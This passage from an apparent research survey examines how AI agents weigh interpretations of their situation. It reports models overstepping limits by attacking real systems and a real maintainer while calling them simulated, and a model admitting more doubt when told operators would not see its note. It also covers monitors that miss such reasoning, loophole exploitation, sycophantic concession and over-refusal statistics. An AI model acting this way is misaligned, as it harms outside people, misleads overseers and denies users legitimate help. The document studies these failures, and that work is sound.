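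By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It also revised the July account's more hopeful observation that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. When researchers reran that model from the point where it had recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each set of ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might carry on indefinitely.

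In September, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the four incidents. The agreement covers an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. UK AISI said in October that it was also sharing its transcripts with METR. An outside review matters because Anthropic was assessing its own models and UK AISI was investigating an incident in its own test.

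### The same evidence in and out of context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding text. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly said that an output was such evidence in three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of a simulation in 72% of its actions and did not address whether the system was real in 27%.

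The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The copies had to answer a question about realism, while the 1% figure counts only the model's unprompted statements. The original model had also been told that it had no internet access, which is a good reason to start with a low prior for "real". But the model described most of the evidence for reality as evidence for a simulation, and a low prior does not justify that.

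The research model gives a fairer comparison because it was discussing whether its situation was real. It labelled 31% of its evidence as pointing to a real system, while separate copies gave that label to 66%. When researchers replayed the deliberation, it ended at "simulation" 75% of the time, so the original conclusion was not a rare mistake.

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers at the peak, shortly after it committed to uploading the package. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

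Part of this change came from how the software managed the model's input. When the record of a long run no longer fits, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Admissions fell to near zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second. The summaries added no new evidence about the outside world, so the model's answer seems to have depended heavily on how its history was written.

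### Momentum from earlier actions

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued mainly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers reran the model from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came last in its input, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder.

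The reminder was still in the input three turns later, and nothing had contradicted it. Anthropic calls this a *momentum effect* and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. These reruns began with the model's earlier actions in its input, so they measure its willingness to continue an attack rather than to start one.

A model's own text can also influence its choice more than its surroundings do in a much simpler setting. Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision in a grid world with part of the reasoning from another, where the agent had chosen a different move. When forced to answer, the agent gave an average probability of 60 to 67% to the move it had chosen in the decision the reasoning came from, and only 13 to 17% to the move it had originally chosen for the grid it was shown.

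Okcu and colleagues found a similar effect when they added a single sentence claiming that the agent's second-choice move was correct. When the agent had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, it always switched to the suggested one. When that probability was 95% or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. Because the agent was forced to answer without further reasoning, these figures probably overstate how often it would have made the suggested move after reasoning more.

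### Doubts that did not change the action

Clearer evidence that its target might be real did not make Mythos 5 less likely to act, which suggests that misreading the evidence was not the only reason it went ahead. Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to the upload and made the surroundings look more real, for example by adding realistic certificate details. The share of runs in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one run it wrote that the site looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

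Only an unambiguous statement made a clear difference. When the tool output included a statement that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these runs, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

The model could also put a number on its doubt without acting on it. When researchers asked for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%, which is far above the threshold for stopping if a mistake would do a thousand times as much harm as success would do good. When they asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge, lowered it to at most 1 or 2%, and continued. Across all the cases where the model admitted that harm was possible and had to explain why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

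The model's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary follow-up answers and in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that its operators would not see. Anthropic also used a tool that describes activations in words to look for doubts missing from the model's text. For 44 of the 234 actions where the text called the environment simulated, a description from the tool suggested that it was real. These descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic considers this weak evidence.

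Opus 4.7 already correctly treated the company as real, so a record showing that the company had existed for years did not change its behaviour. It still took some action against the site in about two thirds of runs. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23% of runs, nearly all of which involved only reading, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. The model almost never addressed whether the company had agreed to the attack.

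### Arguments that all point one way

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, UK AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the same split between statements and actions. They took the compaction summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added as many as 16 clarifications, such as a statement that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer.

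After about four clarifications, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued to prepare or carry out the attack in each of 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and the Claude models Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 also often continued in situations where, when asked separately, they said that real people would be harmed. Opus 5.5 did not attack. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

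They also identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons that models gave for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is about as likely to appear in a real person's project as in a simulated one's. In 34%, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

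All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. The researchers took these arguments from the models' own answers, so a model that usually reaches the wrong conclusion will supply more bad arguments for it. But less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

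The model's stated belief also moved against the evidence. As its attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 clarifications in its summary. Another model judged that the tool results were evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of those 25 runs, were neutral in six, and supported a connection in one. Telling Mythos 5 to investigate the question did not help either. It concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models mostly said "real".

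### Other models and suspected tests

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 other simulated exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
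| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the one for Opus 5.5, because GPT-5.5 mainly cites practical obstacles and might attack when there are fewer of them.

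The good results of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because these models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, and that suspicion generally led them not to attack. GPT-6 Astra correctly said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attacks may overstate what it would do on a real network. Suspicion can therefore make a model look better or worse than it would be in practice, depending on whether it suspects a test of its behaviour or a simulation.

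Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's measured rate of 0.76% in its internal use. They recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated.

### Beliefs and moves in the grid world

The grid world used by Okcu and colleagues has no victims and no story about a simulation, and the agent can see the whole grid. The agent's actions still often changed without a matching change in its stated beliefs. The researchers recorded 682 changes in its preferred move and asked it six factual questions about its surroundings before and after each one. The correctness of at least one answer changed in only 14 cases (2.1%). In 66 of the 161 cases where the agent switched from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

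Reasoning brought the agent's actions closer to its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues estimated how much value the agent lost by not choosing the best move according to its own apparent beliefs and preferences. This loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 afterwards. The agent was a small model in an artificial task, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such mismatches occur elsewhere. But they show that an agent can act against what it correctly reports even when it has no harmful action to justify.

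### Three explanations

Mythos 5 may have decided too early that it was in a simulation and then interpreted everything on that assumption. This fits the difference between the model and its separate copies, the fading effect of the reminder, and the drift in UK AISI's experiment. If this early commitment was the main cause, it would have helped to keep considering that the situation might be real, for example by having a fresh copy assess the evidence before each risky action.

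The timing fits early commitment less well, because the model was most willing to admit that its actions might have real effects just after it had committed to its plan. It seems to have decided what to do before settling on an interpretation. More realistic evidence also made it reconsider its interpretation without changing what it did. Early commitment explains the research model's behavior better. When researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, it backed off in every run, compared with 14% of runs after a neutral statement.

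The models may have favoured whichever interpretation let them continue the task. The one-sided errors that UK AISI reported are the best evidence for this. When Anthropic let the research model end the task without penalty if its environment was broken, the model did so in every run, within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone. Pressure to finish therefore seems to have been part of the problem.

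A longer list of hypotheses would not have been enough in that case, because the same model would have judged how well the evidence fitted each one. A separate judge might do better, but only if the model's arguments do not persuade it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's chain of thought and about 50% when it could not.

The source of the bias is still unclear. UK AISI suspects that training rewards conclusions that help a model finish its task, but it had no direct access to the training process. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes, and these did not become more common during training.

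Mythos 5's choices may not have depended much on whether the systems were real. In five places, it responded to signs that they were real by noting that its next step would work either way, though it was not considering a harmful action in any of them. In UK AISI's replication, the share of attacking runs that contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. If an agent would act the same way under both interpretations, keeping both open does not change its behavior, so it needs a rule about what it may do while in doubt.

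The model was probably not completely indifferent, because an unambiguous statement stopped the upload in some runs. Anthropic also recreated the situation in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. In none of those did it say that both the systems and the people were real. Apparently, a harmless interpretation only had to be possible, not probable, for the model to continue. If so, the attack continued partly because the model had not ruled out a simulation.

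## How open interpretations can be exploited or lead to indecision

If an agent continues whenever a harmless interpretation is possible, a person who wants its help only has to supply one, or the agent may find one itself. An agent that takes every possibility seriously can also hedge, refuse or hesitate so much that it stops being useful.

### Choosing the convenient reading

Suppose an agent has 100 gold rings and a user asks for "some" of them. The user almost certainly wants more than one, but a single ring would arguably satisfy the request. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gave models this choice and told them to keep as many objects as possible but also to comply with the user.

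Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give one, even when it had 10,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models usually gave more. When asked separately whether the user wanted one object or several, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini always answered correctly, so they could identify the intended reading but often acted on the other one.

Another test used a card game with an ambiguous scoring rule. A player earns 10 points if the card is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. A black, heart-shaped card with an H earns 10 points if the first two conditions belong together and 90 if the last two do. The researchers also swapped the payoffs, so a model that always grouped the conditions the same way would gain nothing on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most by changing its grouping to suit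 the payoff, though far less than the maximum possible. When the rule allowed only the lower score, it accepted that score 93% of the time.

Some models wrote out their reasoning about the ambiguity. Llama wrote that "some" usually implies a small, unspecified quantity and then picked the smallest. Claude listed both groupings and wrote that it would argue for the one worth 90 points because it had to get as many points as possible. Choi and colleagues caution that this written reasoning may not faithfully explain the models' choices.

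A model that considers only one interpretation can misunderstand a request, but it can't choose the reading that best serves its own goal. Still, the researchers assigned the goal, and giving one ring arguably follows both instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that models look for loopholes unprompted. The models are also old, and Qwen versions trained on long reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 did not exploit the loopholes. An agent avoids the problem if it weights each reading by how likely the user is to have meant it, regardless of what the agent would gain.

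### What an innocent story is worth

Some requests are harmless from most people but dangerous from a few. Someone who intends harm can offer an innocent explanation, and a model that believes it will give the harmless interpretation more weight. How much weight the explanation deserves depends on how likely people with harmless intentions and people with harmful ones are to give it.

Suppose 1,000 people send the same request and 50 of them intend harm. If 10% of the harmless senders mention a professional reason and half of the harmful senders invent one, 95 harmless and 25 harmful senders give a reason. Of these 120 people, 21% intend harm, compared with 5% of all senders. Giving a professional reason is then evidence of harmful intent, because people with something to hide have more motive to give one. A reason that the model can check is better evidence of harmless intent, because it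 is harder to fake.

When the same person repeats a claim on the same grounds, the repetition adds no evidence, but it still influences people. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 1977 experiment in which students judged statements more valid if they had seen them in earlier sessions, whether the statements were true or false. The effect of repetition on language models varies from model to model. In the three small models that *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines, a wrong opinion pressed over several rounds changed more answers than one stated once.

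### Answers that change under pressure

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured it in long conversations. A second model played a user who was sure of a false claim and argued for it for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each time. A conversation counted as collapsed when the tested model asserted the claim as its own unconditional view. The table shows the share of conversations that had collapsed after 5 and 25 turns, for false facts and for stereotypes.

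| Model | Facts, 5 turns | Facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for facts include the 2 to 8% of questions on which a model did not give the correct position even in its first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies and agreed with a human on 88% of a sample.

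In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek explained that they detect metal, but gave in at turn 12. In its chain of thought, it recognised that agreeing would be a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the correct interpretation was still present in the reasoning in 50 to 89% of the analysed cases where a model gave in, but the models left it out of their replies.

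### Yielding and justified revision

A model that changes its answer under pressure may be correcting a mistake. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small models multiple-choice questions, then replied only that the answer seemed wrong and asked if they were sure. With 96 tokens to respond, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

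If k is the share of right answers that a model abandons and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, a challenge raises accuracy only when

initial accuracy < c / (c + k)

For the longer replies, the threshold is 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. Qwen3-4B started below that, at 66%, so the challenge helped. If it had started at 90% with the same two rates, the challenge would have made it worse.

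Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked frontier models each moral question many times. Because some answers change even without pressure, they then replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to compare the results. A fairly confident opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when a model's own answers had been divided than when they had all agreed. Part of that difference is reasonable, since even weak evidence can tip an evenly balanced judgement.

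The experiments also included arithmetic problems, where changing an answer can be right or wrong. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and corrected itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Measuring only how often the models changed their answers would miss this difference.

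Training a model to resist pressure can make it resist evidence too. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave up right answers under unsupported pressure and how often they corrected wrong answers after reading a reference note. Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers in 70.5% of cases and corrected wrong ones in 60.7%. Qwen3-8B gave up right answers in only 17.1% of cases and corrected wrong ones in 53.7%, so a model can resist most pressure and still use evidence. But training Llama to withstand pressure on a fact-checking task made it yield 32.9 percentage points less often and correct itself from the note 53.7 points less often. Training for both goals together reduced this conflict but didn't remove it.

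Stronger models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) presented models with claims that contradicted their answers. Half of the claims were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the claim 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a credible source such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% and 27% of the time, so it seems to resist users partly because it resists contradiction from any source.

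Shapira and colleagues also told models that only a private grader would see the answer, but this hardly changed how often the models followed the user. This suggests that models are not only trying to please, but also give a user's claim too much weight as evidence. Tang and colleagues read models' reasoning, which points to deliberate concession. Both explanations may be right, since a model may treat a single claim as evidence but give in to a twentieth objection that it has identified as wrong.

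### Rules that no argument reopens

If each of 25 arguments had an independent 5% chance of persuading a model to do something harmful, a person who tried them all would have a 72% chance of succeeding. If the model follows a rule that no argument can change, trying more arguments doesn't help. The rule also protects the model from its own reasoning, because a model that has convinced itself that a request is harmless will think an exception is justified. But the model still has to recognise which requests the rule covers, so a misleading description can get around it.

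The opposite mistake is following a rule even when breaking it would clearly be better, which philosophers call *rule-worship*. J. J. C. Smart raised this objection in 1956 against a moral theory based on rules. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, endorses a version of it against people who keep to a plan that no longer serves their aims. The objection is strongest when an agent can reliably recognise exceptions to the rule. If somebody is manipulating the agent's judgement about exceptions, following a rule that is wrong in some cases may still be better overall.

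Suppose one sender in 10,000 intends harm, answering a harmless sender produces a gain of 1, and answering the harmful one produces a loss of 1,000,000. Even if a model that judges case by case never refuses a harmless sender, it must stop the harmful one more than 99% of the time to do better than refusing everyone. A fixed rule of refusal is therefore hard to improve on when the possible loss is this large.

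Such rules harm people with unusual but legitimate needs. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks with different targets, from ordinary human proteins to toxins and proteins from dangerous pathogens. The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the requests. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models (99.8%) carried the same policy code, which suggests standard templates rather than a judgement about each case. Grok 4.20 separated the risk levels best but ranked seventh by refusals, so refusing more did not mean distinguishing better. In an automated research project, a refusal at one step can stop all the later ones.

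Developers also use separate filters to enforce such rules. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 fell back to the weaker Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in one set of tests, mostly science questions. Another tester saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter blocked Opus 5 on 17.4% of the prompts in a test of needless refusals, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore caused about three quarters of the refusals, and making the model more willing to weigh interpretations would not have prevented those.

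### Refusals, hedges and questions

How often models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on the test. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, the models in the *Door-in-the-Face* paper refused 0.4 to 2.8%. On the newer and harder FalseReject, they refused 15.2 to 45.2%.

Models that are more cautious about harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones too. *SSP-Bench* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.84 between how safely models handle harmful prompts and how often they refuse benign ones. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. This trade-off is not inevitable, though. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests safely at a high rate and had among the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model.

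A model can also avoid committing by answering vaguely. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that models in five languages respond ambiguously to false claims and obscure their corrections with affirmative phrasing. The wording of a correction is related to how well it changes people's beliefs, so a reader may still believe the false claim. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 frontier models hedged but partly complied with the highest-risk requests. Partial help can be the best reply if it leaves out the dangerous details, but adding a warning to a complete answer doesn't make it much safer.

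Tests of clarifying questions have mostly found that models ask too few. But asking too many could cancel the benefit, because people who start approving things out of habit will miss more of the harmful ones.

### Switching before finishing

A model may abandon a promising line of reasoning before finding out whether it works. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this *underthinking*. When they tested early reasoning models on difficult mathematics and science questions, wrong answers on average used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more switches between approaches. In one 7,681-token answer, the model began with an approach that could have solved the problem, left it after 411 tokens, and tried 24 others before guessing.

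Wang and colleagues report that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one approach that could have led to the right answer. This figure may be much too high, because the models that judged the approaches could see the correct answer, and in a check they accepted about 18% of the wrong approaches. If those errors were independent, a response with ten wrong approaches would appear to contain a correct one 87% of the time. Hard problems also cause both switching between approaches and errors. *SmartSwitch* (2025) likewise finds more underthinking on harder problems and in wrong answers, but this correlation doesn't establish whether underthinking causes the errors.

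Changing the behaviour gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues made words such as "alternatively" less likely for a while after each switch of approach, which improved accuracy without retraining the model. However, this also discourages a model from leaving an approach that is wrong.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, therefore discouraged switching only where the previous approach could have led to a correct answer. At each point where a model had switched, they made it continue with its previous approach until it reached an answer. If the answer was correct, they trained the model to prefer that continuation to the original switch. Across four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this cut the average number of tokens by 19 to 35% and raised accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points, so at least some of the switching had been harmful. Accuracy also rose on programming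 problems, although the training used only mathematics.

Underthinking can occur alongside the early commitment seen in other experiments, since a model may hold on to a guess while trying one method after another. A model that abandons a method without testing it doesn't learn whether the method works. An agent investigating a slow website would make the same mistake by moving from the disk to the software update and then to the network without finishing a test of any of them. It would have kept three hypotheses open but learned nothing about how likely each one is.

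### Elga's two bets

Indecision can harm an agent even when it judges the evidence correctly. Elga asks how someone should act when the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability. Suppose a person can say only that the probability of rain tomorrow is between 10% and 80%, and somebody offers them two bets in quick succession.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
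| Both bets | +5 | +5 |

The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about the money, and learns nothing about the weather in between. If p is the probability of rain, the expected values are

A: 15 − 25p

B: 25p − 10

Bet A is worth taking if p is below 60%, and bet B if p is above 40%. Any exact probability meets at least one of these conditions, so someone who has one never has reason to decline both bets. But if p ranges from 10% to 80%, bet A could be worth anything from 12.5 to −5, and bet B anything from −7.5 to 10. Neither bet is clearly good, so it seems permissible to decline each one. Someone who declines both gets nothing, although taking both would have guaranteed a gain of 5.

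Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent always has exact probabilities. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepts instead that declining both bets can be rational. Elga finds this implausible but admits to having no further argument against it. Other replies try to keep the range and still rule out declining both:

- **Use the midpoint.** The person acts as if the probability were 45% and takes both bets. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague for an exact probability, it is also too vague to fix an exact price for every bet.
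- **Narrow the range after each choice.** Declining bet A would narrow the range to 60–80%, which makes bet B attractive. But declining a bet reveals nothing about the weather.
- **Make a plan.** Someone who declines A also resolves to accept B. Elga replies that B offers the same money at the same odds whether or not A came first, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.
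- **Judge the whole sequence.** Each refusal is acceptable alone, but the two together are not. Elga's objection to plans applies here as well.

The last two replies look stronger if an agent may choose a policy for both bets before the first offer. An agent whose rule is to pick the option with the best worst case declines each bet when it considers them separately, because their worst expected values are −5 and −7.5. If it compares policies for both bets, it takes both, because together they guarantee 5. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) lists his earlier description of one such rule among the original paper's errors. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler disputes that Elga's principle about sequences of choices favours exact probabilities.

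An agent can keep several hypotheses open without running into this problem, provided it gives them definite weights. Suppose it has three weather forecasts that put the chance of rain at 10%, 50% and 80%, and it trusts them with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its overall probability of rain is

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36

Bet A is then worth 6 and bet B is worth −1, so the agent takes A and declines B. The spread of forecasts is as wide as the original range, but the agent can still choose.

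Definite weights make the two choices consistent only if they stay the same from one choice to the next, and they don't guarantee that the probability of rain is correct. If an agent estimates a 65% chance of rain when considering bet A and 35% when considering bet B, it will decline both, even though each estimate is definite. A language model that recalculates its probabilities each time can make this mistake when the wording of the question changes. Recording the weights and using them for both bets would prevent it.
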